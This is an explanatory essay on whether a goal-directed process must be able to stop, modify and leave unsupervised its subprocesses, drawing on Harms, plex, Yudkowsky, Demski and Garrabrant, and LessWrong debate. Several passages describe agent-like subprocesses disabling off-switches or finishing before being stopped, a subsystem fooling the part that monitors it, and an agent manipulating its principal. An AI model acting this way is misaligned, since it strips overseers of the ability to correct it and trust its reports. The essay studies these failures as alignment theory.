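# Does a goal-directed process need to be able to stop, change and leave unsupervised its own subprocesses?

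## The claim and what it means

A mind or program that pursues a goal usually splits the work into parts, and a part can pursue its own task at the expense of the whole. The AI safety writer plex gives an everyday example. A process in someone's head seeks caffeine, settles on coffee, and starts a smaller process to get some. The coffee machine is broken, so the caffeine process switches to tea. The coffee process should then stop. It should not keep pushing the person to go to the nearest coffee shop, and it certainly should not sabotage the tea-making because tea is an obstacle to getting coffee.

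plex thinks that carrying on is the default if the coffee process is an agent, meaning a system that models possible futures and picks its actions by their predicted results. Such a system steers towards whatever it aims at. If it aims at coffee and nothing else, the parent's change of plan is one more obstacle, much like the broken machine.

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI), had stated the general point earlier, in a comment of 25 January 2025 on the forum LessWrong. He wrote that the "terminal-goal seeking cognition", meaning whatever part of a mind pursues its final aim, "needs to be able to abort, modify, and avoid babysitting its subcognition". He linked this to a "natural pressure" he expected on subprocesses, "insofar as" they are like agents, to become *corrigible*, which roughly means accepting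 and assisting correction by those they serve (their *principals*). He gave the example of chasing money, which is fine until it undermines the ends that the money was for, and he regarded that as akin to a failure of corrigibility.

The comment was a reply to *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing*, a 2025 post by John Wentworth and David Lorell. They argued that an instrumental goal, one pursued only as a means to another goal, comes with built-in limits. For example, a cook who needs cocoa for a cake has reason not to smash the eggs on the way to the shop, because the cake needs eggs too. They hoped that the same limits recur across so many goals that one could build an AI from instrumental goals alone, with no final goal, and that it would keep out of other agents' way.

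Harms disagreed with most of this, and the remark about subcognition belongs to the part he accepted. He did not think it settled much, either. That an agent won't want to build itself incorrigible limbs struck him as not very important. What he wanted to know was whether people can build an AI that behaves like a limb even as it becomes vastly more powerful than the process supervising it. (His own research proposes an AI whose only goal is corrigibility, so the question is close to home.)

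### Goals, processes and agents

A process pursues a *terminal goal* for its own sake and an *instrumental goal*, or *subgoal*, only because that goal serves another.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, puts the distinction into a small piece of mathematics. A decision-maker has a list of actions, a list of possible outcomes, a utility function U that scores the outcomes, and a probability P(O | A) for each outcome O given each action A. The expected utility of an action is

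EU(A) = Σ U(O) × P(O | A),

where the sum runs over all the outcomes, and the decision-maker takes the action with the highest total. Yudkowsky's example is a sister with pneumonia. Her survival scores 1 and her death scores 0. With penicillin she survives with probability 0.9, without it with probability 0.3, so the two actions have expected utilities of 0.9 and 0.3 and the penicillin wins. Nothing in the utility function mentions penicillin. All of its value comes from the probabilities, and if the decision-maker came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, the same utility function would recommend keeping it away from her.

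Yudkowsky treats instrumental goals, which do not appear in the formula, as a shortcut in the computation. A planner cannot list every possible sequence of actions, but if some state B tends to lead to C no matter how B is reached, the planner can look first for a suitable B and then for a way to reach it. The planner should drop the shortcut where that pattern fails. For example, someone who needs to get into their car to drive to the shop would not rip the door off with a steam shovel, even though that would get them in.

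In one of his cases, someone who wants chocolate plans to drive to the supermarket and pockets the car keys. The radio then reports that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate there, so the person takes the keys back out and orders a chocolate pizza instead. This superficially resembles plex's case, but no part has to stop any other part. A single planner holds the whole chain of reasons, so it no longer has a reason to carry the keys once the chocolate is gone. plex's problem arises because the parent has handed the subgoal to something that holds it separately. The coffee process may have only the goal "coffee", without the parent's reason for wanting it.

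Arbital's *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences*, an entry in an online encyclopedia that covered AI alignment, describes the same gap in terms of how values are counted. One can assess terminal value at a single point in the web of causes and effects, regardless of what happens later. Instrumental value depends on the future that an event leads to, and anyone who adds up all the instrumental values in the web may count some value twice. A coffee process that scores coffee as good whatever happens next is treating an instrumental value as a terminal one.

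The *parent process* is the process that has the higher goal and starts or directs others to serve it. A parent process can itself serve a further goal. For example, the caffeine process is a parent to the coffee process, but caffeine is presumably a means to staying awake. Harms's sentence is only about the process that seeks the terminal goal, but his reason for it, that a part can undermine the goal it was supposed to serve, applies equally well to parent processes a level or two down.

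A *subprocess* is any computation or activity that a parent runs to serve its goal. A *subagent* is a subprocess that models outcomes and chooses actions to reach a goal of its own. In a restaurant kitchen, the pastry chef is a subagent, while the egg timer is only a subprocess. Many subprocesses fall somewhere in between, which is presumably why Harms wrote "insofar as".

Subgoals and subagents are easy to confuse. The reply to Harms under the Wentworth and Lorell post was that he had read a point about subgoals as a point about subagents. He took this well, and explained that he sees corrigibility as a property of agents and doesn't really know what a "corrigible goal" would be. For his own claim, processes are the right subject, because a parent process that drops a goal still has to stop whatever is pursuing it.

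The coffee process may not be a subagent in this sense. One commenter on plex's example, who had worked in computational neuroscience for a couple of decades, holds that the human brain can do only one piece of strategic planning at a time. Goals would then compete for use of the planner, but they would not form plans against each other, because forming such a plan takes the whole planner. Others in the discussion, including plex, think that much goal-directed work happens in parallel and outside awareness. If the commenter is right, the example describes a competition for attention more than a fight between agents, which would weaken it as psychology. The objection would matter less for programs, where a parent can start a second planner and leave it running.

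### The three abilities

To *stop* a subprocess is to end its activity, whatever state that leaves behind. Harms's word is "abort", which can suggest something more. A plan is *abortable* if one can break it off midway with very little net effect on the world. Harms requires only that the parent can stop its subprocesses, and a parent can stop many plans that are not abortable in this sense. For example, the caffeine process can call off the coffee trip at any moment, even when its owner is already halfway to the shop.

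To *modify* a subprocess is to change its goal, its method or its limits while it exists. For example, the caffeine process might change the goal from "get coffee" to "get tea", rule out the coffee shop, or allow the search five more minutes. A parent that could only stop its subprocesses could get some of the same effect by ending the coffee process and starting a tea process, but it would lose any information the coffee process had gathered, such as where the clean mugs are.

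"Avoid babysitting" differs from the others because it describes something the parent doesn't have to do. *Monitoring* means using the parent's time or computation to find out what a subprocess is doing, and Harms's phrase means that the parent doesn't need to monitor, though it still may when it likes. A caffeine process that had to follow every step of the coffee process would more or less be doing the job itself, and would gain little by starting a second process. It may also learn about the broken machine without monitoring, because the coffee process reports the failure.

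Monitoring differs from *forward-checking*, Harms's term for testing a proposed step against the higher goal before taking it. A subagent can forward-check its own steps if it knows what the higher goal is. For example, the coffee process could check whether a trip to the shop still serves the need for caffeine before starting it. A parent process has less to monitor when its subprocesses forward-check reliably.

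### What "needs" could mean

Harms wrote that the higher process "needs" these abilities. This could be a design rule, a prediction or a condition of agency, and different evidence would be relevant to each.

As a design rule, the claim is that a well-built process should have these abilities because they help it achieve its own goal. Comparing designs with and without them would test this. If the caffeine process that cannot call off its subprocess keeps ending up at the coffee shop when there is already tea at home, that supports the rule. Cases in which the power to interfere does more harm than good count against it.

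Read as a prediction, the claim is that training or evolution will produce processes with these abilities. Harms's mention of a natural pressure suggests this reading. plex explicitly makes the prediction for minds like ours, expecting that conflicts between a process and its subprocesses disrupted enough thinking to favour general-purpose ways of controlling the subprocesses, such as kill-switches and progress reports. The prediction could be wrong even if the design rule is right, because processes without these abilities may work well enough to be selected. For example, someone trying to save money may feel tempted to order a pizza very quickly, so that they finish before they think about the price. If that is a subgoal evading its supervisor, then human minds contain at least some parts that the supervisor does not reliably control. Evidence about real brains and trained networks is much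 more useful for testing the prediction than stories about ideal planners.

If the claim is a condition of agency, a whole without these abilities does not count as pursuing its goal at all. This is by far the strongest reading, and a single clear counterexample would refute it. The pizza buyer looks like one. He is saving money badly, but it would be strange to say that he is not trying to save money. A company that finds it almost impossible to dismiss its staff can also still pursue a profit. A defender could reply that the less a whole can control its parts, the less accurate it is to describe the whole as pursuing its goal. That seems plausible, but it is a much weaker claim than the original condition.

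Harms's comment fits the design rule best. His reason is that an uncontrolled part damages the higher goal, and he describes incorrigible limbs as something an agent won't *want* to build. The prediction follows only if whatever shapes the subprocesses, whether a designer or a selection process, responds to that damage. Nothing he says commits him to the condition of agency.

### The parent's power and the part's disposition

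The three abilities in Harms's sentence are powers of the parent process, while corrigibility, which he mentions just before, is a disposition of the subprocess, and either can exist without the other.

An operating system can kill a program whether or not the program is disposed to stop. Most programs have no disposition either way, because nothing in them represents the difference between running and not running. It is just as common for a subprocess to be fully willing to stop when the process that started it has no way to stop it. For example, someone might send a friend out for coffee and then find some tea in the cupboard. The friend would happily turn back if asked, but can't be reached because he left his phone on the kitchen table.

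Even if a parent needs to be able to stop its subprocesses, it doesn't follow that agent-like subprocesses will tend to be corrigible. That takes a further premise, and the natural candidate is that a subagent can model outcomes, including its own end. If the parent stops the coffee process, there will be no coffee, so a capable enough subagent has a reason to disable the off-switch or to finish before the parent can use it. The parent can stop such a subagent only while the parent is stronger and smarter, and this ability is far easier to keep if the subagent is willing to stop. For simple subprocesses, such as an egg timer, the power to stop them from outside is enough, so there is no pressure towards corrigibility.

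The disposition may also be hard to produce. *Simplifying Corrigibility*, another post on corrigibility in subagents, says that an AI which wants roughly what its makers want, and does not resist modification, would try to give itself almost everything people hope for from a corrigible system. The second condition is the hard one to meet. The post calls not resisting modification "anti-natural", meaning that it runs against goal-seeking and will not arise unaided. If so, the pressure that Harms describes would have to produce a disposition that goal-seeking tends to leave out.

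Four questions remain in dispute. When do the benefits of being able to stop or change a subprocess outweigh the drawbacks, given that constraints, internal prices or trust might serve some of the same purposes? Can a parent use that power well over a subprocess it isn't watching? Does a subprocess that defers to its parent count as corrigible under published definitions? And does the arrangement last once the subprocess is stronger than the parent?

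## The case that a parent process needs all three abilities

Harms supported his remark with little more than the example of money, but one can fill in an argument for it:

1. A process with limited time and computation has to split its problem into parts.
2. The goal that it gives to a part has to be simpler than its own goal.
3. In some circumstances, pursuing the simpler goal damages the whole goal.
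4. The parent cannot foresee all of those circumstances.
5. A parent that had to watch every step of its parts would gain nothing by delegating.

The parent process therefore needs to be able to stop its subprocesses, change them, and leave them unsupervised.

The three abilities rest on different premises. Stopping and modifying depend on premises 3 and 4 together. A parent would have no reason to interrupt a subprocess whose goal always agreed with its own. If the goals sometimes conflicted but the parent could list those occasions beforehand, it could include them in the instructions ("get coffee, but give up if the machine is broken"), and the subprocess would stop by itself. Modifying also assumes that a half-finished subprocess is worth keeping, which is not among the listed premises. Leaving subprocesses unsupervised depends on premises 1 and 5. The parent delegated because it was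 short of time or computation, and constant supervision would use up what it had saved.

Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant (2018) provide most of the support for these premises in *Subsystem Alignment*, which MIRI, where Harms works, published in a series about agents that are part of the world they act on. They don't discuss the power to stop a part. They recommend aiming for a unified system that does not work against itself. Someone could therefore accept all five premises and conclude only that we should build better parts. The reply to this objection has to come from premise 4. If nobody can build parts that are good enough for every circumstance, the parent needs some way to deal with the circumstances where they fall short.

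### The stairs and the house

Demski and Garrabrant give two reasons why a mind must divide its work. The first is that nothing can "think" in a single indivisible step, so any intelligence must consist of unintelligent pieces. The second is more relevant here because it concerns parts with goals: splitting a task into subgoals may be the only efficient way to find a solution.

Their example is an agent that builds houses. It should not start a subagent that cares only about building stairs, because that subagent might build a staircase that takes up the whole living room. They want the subgoal to "point back" to the main goal, so that the subagent works only on stairs but cares about them only as part of a house.

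If the stair-builder had the whole goal, it would know that a bungalow needs no stairs and would stop without anyone telling it to. But it would also have to understand everything else about houses. The original agent would then have, as Demski and Garrabrant put it, "a second house-building system inside its head", and would have gained very little by dividing the work.

Perhaps the stair-builder could have a short goal that refers to the long one, such as "help the house-builder get what it wants". Harms points out, in a discussion of how to train AI, that such a goal is simpler than a full list of what someone values, because the agent can work out the details later. But it still has to work them out. Demski and Garrabrant think it would make no sense for a subsystem to learn the larger agent's values, since the subsystem is only useful if its problem is smaller. So premise 2 seems right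 if "simpler" means easier to pursue, but much less clear if it means shorter to state.

The short goal is also what Harms calls fragile, because an agent that wants to help its principal get what they want might manipulate the principal into wanting something easy. Demski and Garrabrant raise a similar problem within a single mind, which is how to get a subsystem to do X rather than convince the wider system that it is doing X. They illustrate this with a deliberately crude design, which they don't consider realistic, in which one part forms beliefs and another uses those beliefs to track how well it is doing. If the second part becomes capable enough, it can improve its measured results by fooling the first. A stair-builder that reports to a house-builder could mislead it in the same way.

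Pointing back may still be possible. A stair-builder can know the ceiling height and the budget without knowing anything about plumbing. It will then avoid some mistakes but not others, and the argument requires only that some mistakes remain.

### Means that become ends

Premise 3 is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. *The AI alignment problem as a consequence of the recursive nature of plans* applies the law to action in general. Every action aims at some target, but complex goals are hard to aim at directly, so people aim at something simpler, which then stops being a good measure of the goal.

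Even the goal of finding the truth can conflict with the larger goal it serves. Davidmanheim, in the comments on *Subsystem Alignment*, imagines a self-driving car that does not know whether hitting pedestrians at 35 miles per hour injures them or kills them. The answer is relevant to how the car should drive, but the car should not gather data to find out. A part of the car whose only goal was to have accurate beliefs would have reason to gather it.

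Harms's example of money fits the same pattern. Someone might take a second job to support their family and end up never seeing them. Money is a slightly special case because it is useful for almost everything, and it can take a long time to notice that earning more has stopped helping.

The sociologist Robert Merton described the same thing in 1940, with rules in place of money. An organisation makes rules to serve its purposes, but its officials come to value following the rules for its own sake, so that "an instrumental value becomes a terminal value". Merton called this the *displacement of goals*. The officials then insist on the procedure whatever the situation and cannot readily adjust. *Social Structure and Anomie* had touched on the idea in 1938, describing groups in which instrumental activities turn into "ends in themselves".

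Merton's case adds to Harms's because the officials in it do exactly what the rules require. An organisation can direct them very effectively by writing more rules, but they are difficult to redirect when the rules no longer fit. If officials are a fair model for subprocesses, training a part to follow its parent's instructions does not by itself make it easy to modify. However, officials have careers and habits, and a parent that builds a part from scratch may be able to leave such things out.

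Imperial College London's *Why your business goals are holding your team back* reports more recent research by Guy Voichek, who studies marketing. He found that making progress towards a goal leads people to think more highly of the methods they have been using and makes them less open to better ones. If subprocesses behaved like this, the ones that most needed a change of method would often be the least likely to suggest it, and the parent would need to be able to impose the change. Imperial's proposed remedy is milder, though, because leaders schedule time for structured reflection and leave it to employees to reconsider their methods.

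### What the parent cannot foresee or watch

A parent can fail to foresee trouble because it doesn't know enough about the part or because it doesn't know enough about the world.

Demski and Garrabrant focus on how little a process may understand about its own parts. Someone solving a hard problem eventually can't see how to divide it further and must rely on trial and error. This may turn up a part that works without revealing why it works or when it will stop working. They use a simplified problem to show how little testing helps. We want a program that only ever outputs 1, a single 0 would be a catastrophe, and we can't understand the code. Some programs of length L print 1 for a long time before they print 0, and BB(L) is the largest number of 1s that any such program prints before its first 0. To be completely sure that a random program of length L is safe, we would have to watch it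 print BB(L) ones.

BB(L) is a form of the Busy Beaver function, which grows faster than any function that a computer can calculate. One might hope that the average program is much easier to check than the worst one. But there are only exponentially many programs of length L, so even if all the others were easy cases, the average delay would be around

BB(L) / exp(L),

and this too grows faster than any computable function.

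The result concerns certainty, and it applies to parts that nobody can read. A parent that wrote its own coffee process is in a much better position. Demski and Garrabrant concede that the problem might be less difficult for subsystems that people design completely or subgoals that an AI explicitly sets up. This would be a serious concession if ignorance of the part were the only difficulty, because plex's and Harms's examples seem to be of exactly this kind.

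But the parent would also have to foresee events. In plex's example, the goal of getting coffee is easy to understand, but the machine breaks anyway. In Yudkowsky's, an earthquake destroys the chocolate even though the plan to drive to the supermarket had no flaw. So premise 4 seems to hold even for parts that the parent understands perfectly.

Premise 5 is too strong. Watching a part often takes less work than doing its job. Solving a sudoku takes far longer than checking the solution, and a house-builder can inspect a staircase in a few minutes. Watching would ruin the benefit of delegating only if the parent had to reconsider each decision as the part made it. The parent would then have to contain a second stair-builder, which is no better than the stair-builder containing a second house-builder. A weaker premise, that watching uses up some of the effort delegation saves, is enough to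 show that a parent does better when it can watch less, but not that it never needs to watch.

### Would minds evolve these controls?

plex's prediction that selection gave minds ways of controlling their own subprocesses offers a different kind of support. Besides kill-switches and progress reports, plex expects a parent to start its subprocess inside a sandbox, meaning an enclosure that limits what the subprocess can affect. The list also has some less pleasant items, such as blind spots that prevent a subprocess from considering certain options, and the expectation of punishment if it disobeys. (plex also thinks that a parent can do without control over a subprocess that it has reason to trust.)

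These correspond fairly well to Harms's three abilities. The kill-switch stops a subprocess, the blind spots and punishments change it, and the sandbox and reports reduce the need to watch it. But plex derives the list by reasoning about what would be useful, much as in the five premises, and then adds that selection tends to find useful things. The match would be more impressive if the list came from observations of brains.

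*Selection processes for subagents* describes ways in which training or evolution could produce the arrangement. In one, an animal faces a predator whose strength it can't yet judge and has no time to wait. It does best to work out how to fight and how to flee in parallel, then act on one plan as soon as it learns how strong the predator is, so it should be able to drop the other plan. In another, a network has to serve goals that vary independently. Training may find it easier to produce several small, agent-like circuits and a "global overseer" that switches between them than one large circuit that serves all the goals. The post presents these hypotheses as rough thoughts, suggests experiments, and explicitly leaves open whether human brains contain subagents at all.

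The evidence from human behavior is mixed. The psychologists Holton and O'Reilly write that humans are "notoriously reluctant to abandon goals". People finish races despite bad injuries, and stay in a slow queue when the next one is moving faster. But Yudkowsky remarks in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* that people usually don't drive to the supermarket once they know the chocolate is gone. Both may be right, because the supermarket trip has lost its whole point, while the injured runner can still finish and has lost only most of the reasons for wanting to. If brains contain kill-switches, they seem to work better when a subgoal has become pointless than when it is still achievable but no longer worth pursuing. The abandoned trip doesn't show that there was a switch, though, since a single planner would also have stayed at home.

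The selection argument also assumes that whatever produces the parts is harmed by the damage they do. This assumption matters in a case Harms discusses elsewhere, a proposed AI that would be indifferent to whether its subagents were corrigible. The AI expects that if people shut everything down, it will be shut down too, and nothing after that matters to it. Harms expects such an AI, unless someone instructs it otherwise, to build subagents that are more like money-maximizers, because those are easier to build. Corrigible subagents would also tend to make less money. Harms's natural pressure therefore has to overcome an opposing one, and it wins only where the parent loses more from parts it cannot correct than it would by building corrigible parts that are harder to build and earn less.

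### Parts that are not agents

Someone might accept the five premises but deny that they support anything close to corrigibility, because most parts have no means of resisting. Demski and Garrabrant consider deliberately building systems from such parts. The house-builder could search over many ways of making stairs without creating anything that cares about stairs or about being interrupted.

They don't think this reliably avoids the problem. A powerful enough search may find solutions that are themselves optimizers, and these have an incentive to become agents. But this worry applies to powerful searches over rich spaces, and many useful subprocesses are nothing like that.

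In a comment on *Subsystem Alignment*, Rohin Shah accepts that the parts may have goals but questions the assumption that they will pursue those goals over the long term. A subgoal can include a time limit, a restricted set of actions, or a limit to "normal" strategies. When Shah writes a post, he mostly just tries to write a good post, without thinking about what it is for, yet he doesn't recheck every word or shorten every sentence as much as possible. He isn't sure why, but suggests that those would be new strategies for him and that he judges new strategies by his overall goals, or that his goal of writing a good post already includes a time limit.

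This seems to me the more interesting of the two objections, because it describes a part that does real planning and still causes no trouble.

Shah's example weakens the argument about the three abilities less than it first appears to. A time limit lets the parent arrange beforehand for a part to stop, and judging new strategies by overall goals is forward-checking. The post-writing process stops, gets corrected, and doesn't need constant supervision. The example does weaken premise 4, because a parent that sets a time limit doesn't have to foresee what will go wrong. It only has to guess how long the part can safely run before attention returns to the larger goal.

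Another commenter, nostalgebraist, makes a similar point using a machine learning model from their own work, which can only choose which of several things to show a user. Even if a superhuman AI replaced the model, nostalgebraist thinks, not much could go wrong as long as the AI could still do nothing else. Davidmanheim replies that the part's goal will be incomplete if the parent cannot pass on its full objective, and that this basic difficulty has nothing to do with how clever the part is. Both can be right, because a narrow output limits the harm that a part with an incomplete goal can do, but the part may still show the user the wrong things.

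So a parent process also needs to be able to stop and modify parts that are not agents. A search for stairs that continues after the owner has decided on a bungalow wastes computation, even though it will never resist being stopped. The objection removes only the pressure towards corrigibility in such parts, which Harms had already excluded by writing "insofar as". It remains unclear how many useful parts resemble agents.

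### The restaurant that closes for renovation

A LessWrong user called mushroomsoup doubted that the pressure applies even to parts that are agents. Their example uses the restaurant from Wentworth and Lorell's post, where several chefs work towards the same overall success. Restaurants sometimes have to close for a while to add seats or upgrade equipment. If the head chef decides to renovate, none of the other chefs can pursue their own goals, such as making good food and earning a living, until the work is done.

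The renovation seems to illustrate Harms's claim. It would be a good counterexample to a different claim, that subgoals of the same final goal never get in each other's way. The head chef stops the other chefs' work for the sake of the restaurant. Suppose one cook hands over the keys and goes home, while another refuses to leave the kitchen because he has soup to make. The restaurant is better off with the first cook, and anyone who could choose what kind of cook to have would choose that kind.

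On that reading, the head chef is the parent process. If he were just another chef whose subgoal was better ovens, the others would have no obvious reason to give way to him. Harms complained in his original comment that the restaurant in the post had no owner. The renovation shows why he wanted one, because somebody has to be able to decide that a month without cooking is worth it.

The chefs' wages complicate the comparison. A chef needs to pay the rent whether or not the restaurant does well, so he has a goal that the restaurant didn't give him and can't take away. The resistance we would expect from real chefs comes largely from that goal. A subprocess that exists only to make soup has no such separate goal, though it may still object to the closure because it would no longer be able to make soup.

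mushroomsoup drew a further conclusion that is harder to answer. Progress towards a final goal does not go steadily upwards, so looking only at what helps locally may be a poor guide to what happens in the long run. Imagine a training process that rewards each cook according to the week's takings. During the renovation, the cook who went home earns nothing, while the one in the barricaded kitchen is still selling soup. The training process would favour the wrong cook, and it would go on doing so unless its rewards covered a period long enough to include the reopening. This leaves the design rule alone, since a builder who takes the long view still wants cooks who will leave when asked. It does count against the prediction that such cooks will appear without anyone aiming for them.

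Harms agreed with the objection and narrowed his claim. He still expected "well-constructed" subprocesses to accept being shut down and not to subvert the level above them. But he thought corrigibility probably involves more than that, perhaps including myopia (roughly, not planning far ahead). He warned against assuming that a well-constructed, agent-like subprocess will have all of these properties.

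## Constraints, prices and trust in place of command

Command is only one way to keep a part from damaging the whole. A parent could instead build the right limits into the task, charge the part for what it uses, or find parts it can trust or bargain with. If one of these works well enough, Harms's word "needs" is too strong, although a parent might still want the power to stop its parts.

### Limits inside the task

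*Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing* puts the limits in the instrumental goal itself. A cook who goes to get cocoa for a cake has reason not to smash the eggs, because the cake needs them too. The cake, as a final goal, has no such limits, so someone who wants nothing else won't mind if the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done.

The reply to Harms restated this in terms of optimisation problems. The final goal is one problem. Each subgoal is a smaller problem, plus constraints that keep it from interfering with the other subgoals. The reply offered this as a rough picture that still lacked a proper formal version, but one way to write it down is this. Let a be a plan for getting cocoa, v(a) how good the plan is at getting it, and hᵢ(a) how much harder the plan makes subgoal i, such as having enough eggs. The errand is then to

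maximise v(a) subject to hᵢ(a) ≤ tᵢ for every i,

where tᵢ is the most trouble of that kind that the cake can tolerate.

Suppose the cake takes three eggs and there are four on the counter. Running to the shop for cocoa takes ten minutes but knocks two eggs onto the floor, while walking takes fifteen minutes and breaks none. Running is the better way to get cocoa, but it leaves only two eggs, so the constraint that three eggs must be left rules it out.

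Any person or search program that solves this problem will leave enough eggs, because the limits are part of the problem. This is why the post's focus on subgoals matters. Nobody has to supervise the solver or give it a good character.

A chef in the restaurant doesn't know what tomorrow's customers will order, so she has to avoid wasting anything that might be useful for the whole range of possible dishes, not just the ingredients of one cake. She also works alongside other chefs who need to find things. If she uses some of the eggs, she should put the rest back where the others would look, or tell them where the eggs are. Her task therefore includes being predictable and leaving information visible, which both reduce the need for anyone to watch her.

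Many of these limits would be the same for every dish, because most cooking needs clean plates, empty counters and money. A chef who cared only about her own cake would grab these early, but one who bakes for the sake of the restaurant leaves them for others, and may wipe down a counter for someone else if she is best placed to do it. If a short list of limits protects most tasks, a designer doesn't have to write a new list for each one.

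Harms doubted that it matters much whether the chefs' goals are instrumental. The chefs all want the restaurant to succeed, and he would expect any two agents who know that they share an end to coordinate and to make their actions easy to read. Wentworth and Lorell accept part of this. Their chef might be happy to ruin a taxi driver in another city, since no dish depends on the driver. The limits protect only what the larger goal needs, or things that so many goals need that protecting them happens to protect outsiders too.

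### What a limit leaves undecided

If the guests cancel while the cook is on the way to the shop, the constraints still forbid breaking the eggs, but none of them requires the cook to turn round. Yudkowsky's account in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* could fill this gap. In that account, a means such as the penicillin loses its value once it no longer serves its end. A cook will likewise go home without an order, but only after hearing that the guests have cancelled, and only if he or she knows the cocoa was for them. A subprocess given only the task and its limits would buy the cocoa anyway.

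The limits do stop a subprocess in some cases. If the cook has the only car and a guest needs to go to hospital, keeping the car makes another subgoal much harder, so the errand's own constraints require the cook to hand it over. An errand that has merely become pointless will continue, but it does little harm. The best thing about the proposal seems to be that a subprocess yields exactly when it would otherwise obstruct another subgoal.

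The limits are hard to set. Harms thinks that constraints are "usually either brittle or crippling", and his example is reversibility. He expects corrigible agents to try to keep their actions reversible, but he doesn't see how to write this as a constraint that allows normal action and can't be gamed. A strict ban on irreversible actions would stop a chef from cracking an egg. If the ban exempts small changes, a clever enough optimiser can get what it wants through ten thousand of them.

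Harms would instead give the agent a rough sense of how reversible things normally are, and have it stop and check with its principal when a plan might fall outside that range. He guesses that an agent with the constraints but nobody to ask would be effectively paralysed.

He doesn't prove that every constraint fails in one of these ways, and some don't seem to. For example, nostalgebraist's model can only choose what to show a user, and it does its job perfectly well. But that job is narrow, and the dilemma is much more convincing for a subprocess that has to act in a kitchen or a city, where nobody can list the acceptable actions.

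Under Harms's remedy, the agent stops by itself to check with its principal. The principal has to be available and give a sensible answer, and the agent has to accept it, but the principal doesn't need to be able to interrupt the agent. So the objection shows that a constrained subprocess needs someone to consult. Showing that it also needs someone who can stop it would take a further argument, presumably one about subprocesses that fail to notice when they should ask.

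### A market inside one mind

A price might work better than a limit that is crippling when strict and useless when loose. Another commenter on the post, who suggested something like this, imagined being the only powerful AI in the world, with many robots but too little computing power to plan all their movements together. It could set up an internal free market, with prices for iron ore, robot-hours and everything else. It would go through its decisions one at a time, look for ways to "make money" on each, and then adjust the prices.

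A small example shows how this works. Suppose a mind has 6 robot-hours to divide between two subprocesses. The first produces a benefit of 12x − x² from x hours, and the second produces 8y − y² from y hours. In both cases each extra hour is worth less than the one before. The mind wants to

maximise (12x − x²) + (8y − y²) subject to x + y = 6.

It charges each subprocess a price p per hour and lets it choose how many hours to buy. The first subprocess gains most by buying x = (12 − p)/2 hours and the second by buying y = (8 − p)/2, so together they would buy 10 − p hours. At a price of 3 they would buy seven hours, one more than is available, and at a price of 5 they would buy only five. At a price of 4 they buy x = 4 and y = 2, which uses all six hours. The benefits are then 32 and 12, for a total of 44, compared with 27 and 15, for a total of 42, under an even split.

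The parent found the best division without comparing the two tasks, and neither subprocess needed to know that the other existed. A second commenter explained why this works in general. Every problem of allocating resources has a twin, its *dual*, which is a problem of valuing them. In this example, take any price p and add up the most that each subprocess could gain after paying for its hours, plus the parent's income from selling all six:

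D(p) = (12 − p)²/4 + (8 − p)²/4 + 6p.

At any price p, no division of the six hours can be worth more than D(p). D is 44.5 at prices of 3 and 5, and its lowest value is 44, at a price of 4. Under the right conditions, the lowest value of the dual equals the highest value of the original problem (*strong duality*), so the prices that solve one also solve the other.

Under the First Welfare Theorem in economics, if a competitive market reaches equilibrium, nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. This result doesn't rely on goodwill among the participants. Balazs Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, describes equilibrium prices as leading even wildly misaligned, self-interested agents to an efficient allocation. A parent process that could rely on this wouldn't have to worry about its subprocesses' goals.

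In such a market, the parent still stops and modifies its subprocesses, but it does so by changing prices. If a robot breaks down and only two hours are left, the price that balances supply and demand is 8. The first subprocess then buys both hours and the second buys none, so the second stops without being ordered to. The caffeine process could likewise stop the coffee process by offering less for coffee once there is tea, so that trips to the coffee shop are no longer worthwhile.

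This works only if a subprocess gives up the hours its budget doesn't cover. The first commenter suggested that corrigibility might then mean abiding by a system of virtual property rights and helping to find side effects that have no price yet. Like the willingness to stop, this is a disposition of the subprocess. A coffee process that ignores its budget and takes the car is as much of a problem as one that ignores an order, and the parent would have to take the car back.

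A subprocess could also exploit the rules without breaking them. *Autonomy-Qualified First Welfare Theorem* (2026) lists the usual conditions for the theorem, including that agents take prices as given. That is a strong assumption when there are only two buyers. Suppose the first subprocess takes into account that buying less lowers the price, while the second takes the price as given. The first then does best by buying only 8/3 hours, and the price falls to 4/3. Its gain after payment rises from 16 to about 21.3, but the total benefit falls from 44 to about 40.4, which is worse than an even split with no market.

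The first commenter answered that the prices are a method of calculation inside one mind, whose parts have no private information and no savings to protect. This is right for subprocesses that only calculate, but it is less reassuring for subagents, which raised the problem of control in the first place. Szentes makes a similar assumption when he applies the theorem to an economy of AI systems. His benchmark result holds under "perfect transparency", meaning that humans can precisely understand and predict what any AI system will do. A parent that understood its subagents this well would have little reason to worry about stopping them.

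### Tasks that no price can divide

Even with obedient subprocesses, the market works only for some kinds of tasks. Suppose there are again 6 robot-hours and two tasks, but each task is worth 10 if it gets 4 hours and nothing if it gets less. At any price below 2.5 per hour, the subprocesses request 8 hours in total, and at any price above 2.5 they request none. At exactly 2.5, each subprocess breaks even whether or not it buys, so together they might request 0, 4 or 8 hours, but never 6. If only one buys, 2 hours go unused, so a market would lower the price, and then both subprocesses would want to buy again.

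The dual shows the same failure. Its lowest value is now 15, the value of one and a half finished tasks. But six hours is enough to finish only one task, for a value of 10, so no price makes the dual's value equal the best achievable value.

Splitting the hours evenly would be the worst choice, because three hours isn't enough to finish either task. Something has to choose one task and halt the other. If both subprocesses start work and use hours at the same rate, the parent has to halt one by the time each has used two hours. After that, too few hours remain to finish either task.

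The second commenter had named two assumptions behind the duality result: agents never prefer less of a good to more, and nobody's demand depends on what others have. The two four-hour tasks satisfy both, but they lack *convexity*, which here means roughly that a mixture of two allocations is worth at least as much as the average of their values. Diminishing returns guaranteed convexity in the first example. Many ordinary tasks, such as building a staircase, lack it because they produce value only when they are finished.

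The assumption about demand can fail too, as the same commenter showed with handbags. A rich person buys an expensive bag, and a poorer person buys the same bag to look rich. The rich person no longer finds it exclusive and gets rid of it, so the poorer person loses interest as well. Once nobody has the bag, it seems exclusive and the rich person wants it again, so the price never settles. Other cases have too many solutions. If two social media sites are each worth more when more people use them, everyone should be on one site, but it could be either. High prices on one site would drive everyone to the other, but somebody first has to decide which site to make expensive. A mind whose subprocesses all benefit from using the same format for their notes would face a similar choice.

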